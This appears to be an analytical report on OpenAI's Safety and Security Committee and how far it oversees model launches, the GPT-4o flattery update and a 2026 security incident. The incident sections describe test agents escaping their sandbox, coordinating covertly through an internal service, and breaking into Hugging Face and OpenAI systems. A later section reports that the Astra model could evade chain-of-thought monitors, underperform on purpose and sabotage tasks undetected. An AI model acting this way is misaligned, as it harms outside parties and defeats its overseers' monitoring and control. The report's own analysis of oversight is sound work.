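OpenAI decided on its own that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That classification matters because the Preparedness Framework, whose current version OpenAI published the day after the model's release, applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. If OpenAI also uses the label to decide which releases are "major", the committee might never have been briefed on GPT-4.1. The framework lets the committee require reports from management, so it could still have asked for a briefing, but its members would have needed to know there was something to ask about.

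GPT-4.1, a model for developers, may have been safe, and writing a long report on every small improvement would waste a lot of the safety staff's time. But management wants to launch models, and it also decides which launches are small enough to skip the report.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became more flattering. It praised bad ideas and validated users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and Altman announced the withdrawal on X.

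In a post on May 2, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Its automated tests looked good, and people in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called that the wrong decision. Its launch process had no test that specifically measured flattery.

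In the post, OpenAI described its checks before a launch, including expert testing, safety evaluations and small trials with users, but did not list a review by the committee among them. OpenAI also promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when the metrics looked good, but did not give the committee a role in those decisions.

OpenAI released this update when it should have delayed it, then withdrew it after users noticed the problem. The update did not come with a new system card, so it probably wasn't a "major" release in OpenAI's terms, and the committee may not have known about it in advance. If it did know, it missed the problem or failed to act. Either way, the case shows a weakness in a system built around major launches, because a routine update to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can affect far more people than the launch of a new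 model for programmers.

That November, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns included the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. The GPT-4o update could harm vulnerable users without coming near a threshold for bioweapons or hacking, yet nothing OpenAI published about the withdrawal shows that the committee asked for it, reviewed it or changed the launch process afterward.

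Only the third case involved a publicly announced delay. In 2025, Altman twice postponed the release of OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years. Anyone can download such a model's weights and run or modify it on their own computers, so OpenAI couldn't take it back if it turned out to be dangerous.

Sam Altman announced the first postponement in June, saying that the researchers had achieved something unexpected and needed more time. In July he postponed the model again, this time indefinitely and for safety reasons. "We need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas," he wrote on X, as quoted by Phillips in *OpenAI delays its first open source AI model challenging DeepSeek*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark,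 who led the work on the model, called it "phenomenal" but said that an open release had to meet a higher standard because "this one can't be deprecated," The Decoder reported.

OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, about three weeks late. By then its staff had retrained a copy, as an attacker might, to test whether it could be made dangerous in biology or hacking. According to the model card, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the retrained copy did not reach the High level.

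The July postponement is the best candidate for one of Kolter's formal delays. It happened while he was chair, it was about safety, and it ended after more testing. But neither Altman nor Clark mentioned the committee in their quoted statements, and an obvious explanation is that OpenAI's own researchers wanted more tests because they could see that an open-weight release was irreversible. The committee could also have caused the delay indirectly by asking for more data, which would make the postponement one of Kolter's "many other times".

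Altman's "we" would fit any of these explanations. A company that delays a model for safety usually announces it on behalf of the whole organization, and it has little reason to tell customers that part-time directors made it wait. More recent announcements have followed the same pattern. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes one example, in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

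The public learned of the July postponement only because Altman had already promised a launch. OpenAI often keeps its launch dates private, so if the committee holds back a model that nobody outside the company is expecting, customers can't tell that it was delayed. Both of the delays that Kolter described could have happened this way.

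## What did the committee do in the 2026 agent incidents and the GPT-6 Astra launch?

OpenAI has said the committee oversaw its investigation of the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026, and that staff regularly briefed it on the security controls the company introduced afterwards. After the breach, OpenAI also slowed its training, delayed GPT-6 Astra and limited what customers could do with it. It discussed the breach and these decisions in five posts between August 7 and September 3 without naming the committee.

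### The Hugging Face breach

ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, has 898 tasks. OpenAI runs it with agents that have some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an isolated environment that is supposed to keep them off the internet and out of contact with each other.

In May 2026, agents in several training runs got around this isolation. They used an internal software service as a message board, and some agents reached the internet. OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before it harmed anyone outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the missed signs in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on August 26.

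| Date | Warning sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that the board existed |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
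| July 4–5 | Agents' activity crashed the software service, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected to the software service | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked its models to the attack on July 20 |

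By July 8, a day after the restart, agents were back on the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, looking for solutions to their test tasks. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it may have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

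OpenAI took a week after the intrusion ended to recognize that its own models were behind it. Not For Private Gain stressed that the company did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. When OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, it stressed that its own security team had discovered the activity (OpenAI, 2026). Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. An alert at OpenAI led its staff to some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face then confirmed that two of them matched ones it had already replaced after the attack.

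The agents also attacked OpenAI. On July 19 they gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. In a separate test that day, another internal model used material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator access. That model was in the same family as Astra, but OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Did anyone tell the committee about the warning signs?

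It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs. In September, Not For Private Gain raised the question but could not answer it from what OpenAI had published.

The sign from late May probably never reached the committee. Even the company leaders who were looking for the cause of the July outage did not know about the message board, so they could not have told the committee. The June 27 alert may well have gone no further than the on-call staff, who saw no need to interrupt the test.

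The committee is more likely to have heard about the July 5 incident, because OpenAI opened a formal security incident and took the service offline. But a briefing that week would probably have described only an outage and a security flaw that staff had fixed, since nobody in charge of the response yet understood that the agents were working together. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days later, so the committee would have had little time to object.

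The regular reports that OpenAI promised the committee in 2024 also don't clearly cover a break-in by a research model during a test, so staff could have sent every promised report without mentioning it. The promised contact with the safety and security teams was a better way for the committee to learn of the break-in, but it depended on someone in those teams recognizing that the break-in was important.

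OpenAI has since accepted that it reacted too slowly. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have". The company is writing a new protocol with severity levels and a required response for each, but its outline did not specify a level at which staff must tell the committee.

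Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed as the incidents came to light and what the committee did in response. Government investigators may find out more about this. Axios reported that in the week the technical report appeared, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents could include briefings to the committee, but investigators may never publish them.

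### The committee's part in the investigation

OpenAI described the committee's role several times during its investigation. On July 21 it said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on strict new controls and their impact, and that the controls were slowing its research. On July 24 a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On July 28 OpenAI said it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

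These statements describe somewhat different jobs. A committee overseeing an investigation might choose the investigators, set the questions or read the evidence as it comes in, but one that reviews the results at the end has much less influence on what the investigators look for. OpenAI did not specify which the committee did. The most concrete detail is that the committee received briefings, which is a fairly passive role.

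In the closing section of the technical report, OpenAI wrote that the investigation and its remedies had been "subject to review" through its established safety governance processes, and then described what the Safety Advisory Group and the committee do in general. It did not say there whether the committee had endorsed the findings or asked for changes. The teams that responded to the incident reported to executive leadership.

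The committee may also have had trouble seeing all the evidence. Experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers. Management could have cited attorney-client privilege to withhold CrowdStrike's work from the committee, which belongs to a separate organization. OpenAI also arranged for two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. They published their own report, so the committee could read their findings without relying on management's summary.

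Independent oversight would have mattered most for OpenAI's own decisions, such as letting the test continue on June 27 and restarting tests on July 7. But OpenAI limited the technical report to technical lessons and left its handling of the warnings to a separate review, which was still going on when the report came out. Managers could take part in judging their own conduct unless the committee insists on a leading role in that review. The California memorandum would give it a good basis for insisting, because it authorizes the committee to oversee and review safety and security practices.

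### Why halting a release would not have prevented the breach

The committee's clearest power, to halt a release, would not have helped Hugging Face. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no launch for the committee to stop. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released to customers with safeguards that were missing from the test, but blocking that release would not have kept the model out of the test environment.

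The harm came from the testing that is meant to make releases safe. A more demanding committee could have increased the danger. If it had asked in June for better evidence of what a model could do, staff might have given agents more time on ExploitGym, in an environment that agents had already learned to escape. OpenAI later found that the longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board.

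OpenAI staff can keep training and testing a model that the company holds back from customers, and can use it for their own work. OpenAI acknowledged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the danger of a model taking unauthorized actions applies to internal development as well as to release.

OpenAI could have prevented the breach by stopping the test in June or by keeping its cyber tests switched off in July. Staff had to make those decisions within hours or days, which is hard for a committee of part-time directors. The committee could have done more by setting rules in advance, such as requiring OpenAI to monitor every agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most internal coding this way, but not the tests that led to the breach. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security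 team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The committee's halting power may not cover training and internal use, so whether it could have imposed such a rule depends on its approval right.

The power to halt a release still gives the committee some indirect influence over testing. It could block the next model's release until the company repaired its test environment, which would give managers who wanted to launch a strong reason to hurry. The repair would protect other companies from a later incident, but it would not undo the harm already done.

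### The pauses and the Astra launch

After the breach, OpenAI announced most of its decisions in its own posts. It paused some work on Astra on August 7. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown, *Path to Astra* set out the plans for Astra's release, and OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) on launch day. Press reports are the main source for two decisions in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), by the Press Trust of India, reported a new pause. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal, said the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

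| Date (2026) | Decision | Who announced or reported it | The committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | OpenAI | Not named |
| August 18 | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold | OpenAI | Not named |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarted the largest run | OpenAI, on September 1 | Not named |
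| September 1–3 | OpenAI rated Astra Critical, then released it with limited cyber functions | OpenAI and OpenAI | Not named |
| By September 25 | OpenAI paused other tool-using work on its most capable models | OpenAI, as the Press Trust of India reported | Role unconfirmed |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Wall Street Journal, via Reuters | Role unconfirmed |
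| November 5 | OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Role unconfirmed |

OpenAI announced the first pause on August 7, after concluding the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. That left the committee little time to deliberate, though its members may have discussed the pause by phone. OpenAI also had a reason to act that did not depend on the committee. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's own framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

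By August 18 the slowdown covered more than Astra. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI had stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Then, for two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work, on its latest models intended for deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that many Astra and cyber workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

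The decision to restart is harder to assess than the pauses. On August 18 OpenAI said it would hold back its largest run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. Ten days later it restarted the run. It said new safety and security requirements were in place, but not who had judged them sufficient.

That judgment mattered because the runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra, and the Preparedness Framework's halt on Critical models would probably cover them. OpenAI could argue that its new requirements were the safeguards needed to lift the halt, but critics could reply that it had not yet added them to the framework.

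### The conditions on Astra

Astra clearly warranted the committee's review because it was a major release and the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. The company acknowledged delaying parts of Astra's "development and release" for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

The safeguards included measures of the kind the committee can require under the California memorandum. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to expand access for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

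OpenAI published test results to support the release. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model could either work on a very hard task or attack the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the second test after studying the breach, and a model can pass a test built around one incident and still fail in an unfamiliar situation.

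A committee reviewing Astra would have had good reason to ask about monitoring. OpenAI had made chain-of-thought monitoring one of its main remedies after the breach, but on launch day it disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

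OpenAI had a reasonable answer to this concern. The evidence came mostly from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor. OpenAI also added monitoring to all customer work that used tools. Still, it was releasing a more dangerous model that was also better at hiding its behavior, and an independent committee should judge that kind of trade-off. OpenAI did not say in the *Safety overview* whether the committee had judged this one.

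### Did the committee have the final say on Astra?

Under the Preparedness Framework, management decides whether to launch, and the committee only "provides oversight", in OpenAI's words. Paragraph 11 of the California memorandum can easily be misread as giving the committee the final say on Astra.

The committee's authority to stop a launch is better documented. OpenAI wrote in its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) that the committee oversees major model releases and can delay one "until safety concerns are resolved". OpenAI did not mention the full board in that sentence, although it had when it announced the power in September 2024. The omission strengthens the case that the committee could delay a release on its own even before the agreements with the attorneys general.

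The committee could have overruled management by objecting to Astra. It is not publicly known whether the committee approved the launch or whether the unpublished contract required its approval. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient for release, without attributing that judgment to the committee.

Christiano joined about a week after the launch, Raj reported, so the four earlier members would have done any review of Astra before its release.

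### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

The September pause followed another escape. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past an internet restriction on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other tool-using work on its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. Both explanations concern what agents did before any release, so the committee's power to halt a release would again have been of limited use.

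GPT-6.1 Astra fits that power much better. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but held it back because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. The company had emphasized that Astra respected such limits when it released the original model a few weeks earlier. The decision came less than three weeks after Christiano joined the committee. He may have influenced it, but the timing alone is weak evidence, since a poor test result could have persuaded management without him.

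GPT-6.1 Astra still seems to have been unreleased in early November, when OpenAI's website listed GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra among its latest models but not GPT-6.1 Astra. In October, OpenAI had also published a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model of that generation. OpenAI therefore appears to have held back one model while continuing to launch others. That would fit a halt ordered by the committee for a particular model, but management could easily have made the same choice.

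On November 5 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it described as advancing "aligned cybersecurity agents". Two months earlier it had restricted Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, so the new product raises the question of who gets access and on what conditions. It would be a natural launch for the committee to review.

Four days later OpenAI announced Control Room, which it described as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". It had promised in its August technical report to build company-wide tools for halting tests quickly, and Control Room may be the result. Such a tool could have helped the on-call staff in June if they had decided to use it.

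### Did the committee act, or did management inform it?

The committee may have acted without OpenAI disclosing it, as happened with the two formal delays. It was already receiving regular briefings in July, so it was in a good position to ask for stronger controls in August.

The lack of any mention of the committee is also not strong evidence that it was uninvolved. OpenAI did not name the Safety Advisory Group in its August 7 announcement, in *Path to Astra*, or in the *Safety overview*. Yet that group, which is required to rate models under the framework, was almost certainly involved in rating Astra. OpenAI could have left out the committee in the same way.

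On the other hand, management had good reasons to make these decisions itself. Its models had just broken into another company, investigators were asking questions, and its framework already called for stronger safeguards on a Critical model. OpenAI would have benefited from saying that an independent committee had required the pauses. When it mentioned the committee in July, while trying to reassure the public, it mostly described the committee's role as receiving briefings and providing oversight.

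Management most likely decided on the August training pauses and told the committee about them. The committee's authority over training is uncertain, and the August 7 decision came almost overnight after a new test result. The committee's role in Astra's release is less clear. It probably reviewed the release, and its questions could have affected the length of the delay or the limits on access, but no public evidence shows that it formally required either. Its role in the GPT-6.1 Astra decision is similarly uncertain, although managers and directors could easily agree to hold back a model that fails a safety test.

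It would be more useful to know what the committee did when OpenAI decided to go ahead than what it did during the pause. Most people in a company will support a pause after a serious breach, but they are more likely to disagree about when to restart a large training run or release a model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI restarted such a run and released such a model within a week. Its new incident rules are supposed to specify who can approve restarting a run, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee will have a part in that decision.

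## What could keep the committee from using its power, or take it away?

The committee has strong formal power but, as far as outsiders can tell, no staff of its own. Three of its five members also help run the company they oversee. The Foundation could try to narrow the committee's authority after notifying California's attorney general, whose consent it does not need. Most of these weaknesses could get worse without the public finding out.

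### Part-time members and no known staff

In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. They work on grants and general operations. For example, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its grants on making society more resilient to AI. The Foundation also had no chief executive, and the coalition thought this was probably limiting its oversight.

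Taylor's testimony that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" suggests the same thing, though he was answering a question about research staff. If Taylor, who chairs both boards, thinks of the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker, he may see little reason to hire people to check the company's safety work.

Staff would matter because the committee's members have other jobs. A director who receives management's summary of a model's tests has to find time to read the underlying reports, notice what is missing and get an answer before the launch. Even a handful of full-time employees could do this for every model. They could also check whether management did what it promised at the last launch.

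The Foundation can easily afford oversight staff. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year after March 2026. Ten staff at $1 million each per year, a generous assumption, would cost 1 percent of that.

OpenAI can reply that the committee already has plenty of help. Kolter testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, and the committee can question them. A small separate staff would know less about the models and might spend much of its time repeating their work. Christiano's arrival also gave the committee a second member who can interpret test results himself.

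This reply is only partly convincing. The 200 people work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews. Audit committees at listed companies face a similar problem, since they depend on figures from the company's own accountants. American law deals with it by having the audit committee hire the outside auditor, who reports to the committee. OpenAI has brought in outside assessors too, but the company signed those agreements, and it is not clear that the committee had any say in them. Christiano adds expertise, but he also has a government job, so he can't replace a full-time staff.

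### What the company has to supply

Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. The two organizations were to set this out in a Support and Services Agreement, which the company cannot end without the Foundation's written consent.

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum does not oblige the Foundation to ask for anything. If the Foundation's board never asked for oversight staff, the company could provide none and still comply. *OpenAI Report Card* therefore overstates the memorandum when it describes it as requiring the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly.

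Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the paragraph because the nonprofit seemed under-resourced. Outsiders can't easily confirm or refute the rating, because the services agreement is unpublished and they don't know what the Foundation has asked for. The criticism applies better to the Foundation's board, which has the money to hire and the right to demand help. Nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company they would be demanding help from.

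Employees borrowed from the company might also hesitate to criticize it. If a researcher lent to the committee for six months reported that a launch was rushed, she would then return to a department run by the people she had criticized, who decide her pay and promotion. She might report it anyway, but staff hired by the Foundation wouldn't face that choice. But she would already know how the company's tests work and whom to ask, which an outsider might take months to learn. A small permanent staff that could borrow specialists would probably work best.

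### The members' own interests

The mission-only rule is supposed to keep the company's finances out of safety decisions, but as dual directors, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have to weigh those finances in the company's other decisions. Paragraph 21 of the memorandum addresses this with annual training, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, on the duties they owe to each board. The training might help a director recognize a conflict, but it is odd for a company officer to help teach directors when their duties to the Foundation should come first.

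D'Angelo has business ties as well. He runs Quora, whose Poe service gives users access to chatbots, and Not For Private Gain called Poe a major OpenAI customer. Customers usually want new models early, so a delay could hurt his business. But Poe also sells access to chatbots from OpenAI's competitors, so it depends less on any one launch.

D'Angelo also holds shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the California memorandum. The review described this as part of a pattern of self-dealing that also involved Altman and Brockman. The narrower concern for the committee is that Cerebras sells computing power to OpenAI and benefits when OpenAI trains and launches more models, so D'Angelo could lose money if the committee slowed them down. This would matter much less if his holding is small.

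D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, when it would have been easier not to, which suggests that he is willing to oppose management. None of the other members appears on the coalition's list of directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, although the coalition compiled the list before Christiano joined. The list includes six of the ten directors at the time, so the committee has fewer such ties than the board as a whole.

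The memorandum does little to keep the committee independent. It bars the committee's chair from being a director of the company, but has no independence requirement for the other members. The independence requirement in paragraph 15 applies to the company's board, which decides for itself whether a director's outside interests are a problem. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell whether D'Angelo would have to sit out a decision. If he did, the other four members could split evenly.

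### The letter from three dismissed employees

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni complained early in October 2026 to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. The three writers had done some of the company's most sensitive safety work, and OpenAI had dismissed them the week before.

Their jobs were closely related to the questions the committee would need to ask. Tomek Korbak had investigated why Astra-class models were harder to monitor and was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead the program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

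According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carried NPR's reporting, the three alleged that OpenAI dismissed them on pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that he had been told he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information.

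Their letter offers an explanation for each case:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies during an investigation so unusual that the company was still writing the rules.
- Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material outside.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the company's IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

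They also denied leaking information to the press about a model design that is harder to monitor, and said nobody had raised with them a rumor about a shared board-level memo.

OpenAI rejected the letter's account in an October 9 note from its research leaders, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but gave no details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

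Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI has kept its evidence private. Both accounts may be partly true, since OpenAI could have had good grounds for the dismissals and still have frightened the people who stayed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni thought colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. Such fear would matter to the committee whatever the company's motives, because the committee depends on employees who are willing to tell it what management would rather leave out.

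The three urged OpenAI to embed outside safety auditors, as Altman had promised in September, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside experts. They did not ask the committee for their jobs back. The research leaders' note endorsed the first two requests. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that, according to Wang, OpenAI's leadership said it strongly agreed with the letter.

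OpenAI followed through on part of this. Balesni had worried that the company would use the dismissals to cut ties with METR, but on November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise to give them the same access as employees.

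The committee does not appear to have replied in public. It may have answered privately, and directors have good reason not to comment on individual employment cases. It could still have looked into the dismissals, since it can require reports from management. It would have a weak case for a say over who works at the company, but a much stronger one for reviewing the rules on what safety staff may share with outside evaluators, because those rules can reasonably be called safety practices.

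### How can employees reach the committee?

OpenAI promised in 2024 to keep the committee in regular contact with its safety and security teams, but it does not seem to have published a procedure for employees to contact the committee directly. The dismissed employees emailed the committee, as anyone can, but they had already lost their jobs and could not be fired for it.

Some employees evidently do talk to directors. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had discussed his work on monitoring "with board members and the C-suite". They didn't name the directors or say whether any sat on the committee. Informal contact like this works well for a senior researcher the directors already know, but a junior engineer who had seen an alarming test result might not know whom to write to, or whether writing was allowed.

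Another route is California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to let employees who work on critical safety risks report serious dangers anonymously. The developer must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in them. At OpenAI, the reports should reach the three committee members who are company directors, and Kolter through his observer seat.

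A quarterly report could be too slow, though. If an employee learns ten days before a launch that staff left a bad result out of the committee's briefing, the committee might not read about it until the model is out. The employee could write to Kolter instead, but would have to give up some anonymity and trust OpenAI to consider the message proper. OpenAI could easily publish an address for urgent concerns and promise that using it is never a breach of confidentiality.

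Outside assessors offer an indirect route, since employees can talk to them. But according to a condition quoted by thezvi, Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The condition applies to publication, so it would not by itself stop Apollo from telling the committee.

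### Can the Foundation take the power away?

The Foundation promised in paragraph 11 of the memorandum that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require mitigations. The same paragraph allows that authority to change without the consent of California's attorney general, though the Foundation must give him advance notice of any material change.

| Change | What the Foundation owes California |
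|---|---|
| Materially changing the committee's authority (paragraph 11) | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
| Materially amending the contract behind the approval right (paragraph 9) | A prompt copy of the amendment |
| Agreeing to a change of the company's control or mission, or to a material cut in Class N rights (paragraph 19) | 21 days' written notice with all the material facts |
| Replacing ordinary members of the committee | Nothing specified |
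| Ending the memorandum (paragraph 27) | The attorney general's written consent |

The committee has weaker protection than the Foundation's Class N shares. A notice of a change to the rights of those shares doesn't count if it omits material facts. Notice of a change to the committee could apparently arrive the day before the change. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense only for matters that require 21 days' notice, which apparently don't include changes to the committee.

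It is unclear how much the Foundation could change by giving notice. On one reading, the notice clause lets it remove even the power to halt releases, as long as it warns California first. The better reading is that the promise sets a minimum and the notice clause covers changes that respect it, such as new procedures or additional powers. Otherwise the words "will continue to have" would mean almost nothing. But the Foundation could argue that the drafters would not have needed a notice clause if the important parts of the authority could never change.

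An open attempt to reduce the committee's powers is not very likely. The attorney general would probably object, and after the Hugging Face breach the publicity would be terrible. The Foundation's board could weaken the committee more easily by leaving it without staff, appointing members who rarely object, or accepting a narrow definition of "safety and security". The board might not have to notify anyone, because the committee's formal authority would not change.

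### What an attorney general could do

When Bonta dropped his objections in October 2025, he promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI," The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. His office can use its quarterly meetings with the company for this, because paragraph 18 also requires OpenAI to help set the agenda and supply timely information. The memorandum does not require the committee's members to attend, but the office could put the committee on the agenda and, if Kolter did not attend, ask why.

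If the Foundation broke its promises, the attorney general could sue in San Francisco Superior Court under paragraph 24. The most direct remedy would be an order to restore the committee's authority. This should be practical because the committee belongs to the Foundation, which signed the memorandum and whose board could comply by passing a resolution. A dispute over the approval right would be harder to resolve because the company did not sign the memorandum. The attorney general would probably have to make the Foundation enforce its own contract with the company.

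A lawsuit may also be too slow to prevent a release. If the company launched a model over the committee's objection, millions of people could be using it before a judge heard the case. The attorney general could ask for an emergency order, but only if someone told his office in time. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to report a disagreement between the committee and the company.

The attorney general also kept his ordinary powers over charities. In paragraph 28 he "reserves all rights and waives none", and his decision not to oppose the recapitalization depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information. If OpenAI misled him, he could in principle reopen the matter, but this power is more useful as a threat, because a court would be reluctant to undo a restructuring after investors had put in more than $100 billion.

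His office is already investigating one failure, the Hugging Face breach, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also demanded documents from OpenAI on its safety incidents. Enforcement will depend on how much the attorney general cares about a promise that the public can't check. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are elected, so their priorities can change.

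### How *Musk v. Altman* ended

Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its mission through a private lawsuit, but the jury decided in OpenAI's favor because he had sued too late. The verdict did not establish whether the nonprofit's board had supervised the business properly. It also did not change the committee's authority, which still rests on the agreements of October 2025.

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert witness on nonprofit boards, Piedmont Exedra reported. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. He was a paid witness giving an opinion on facts that Musk's side still had to prove. But his reasoning applies to the committee.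 If management skipped a review and nothing went wrong, the committee would still have a serious problem, because next time it might be unable to stop a dangerous release.

The trial also produced the best evidence against the common criticism that the nonprofit doesn't control OpenAI's business. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told reporters that nonprofit control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. Kolter's account of two formal delays, which became public only because Musk sued, is some evidence that it has, though the account leaves a lot out.

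### The annual report

Under paragraph 17 of the memorandum, the company must publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that no report had appeared. The recapitalization's first anniversary passed on October 28, and there seems to have been no news coverage of a report in the following weeks. OpenAI may have published one quietly, or it may be late. The memorandum sets no date, so the company could also argue that its first report isn't due yet.

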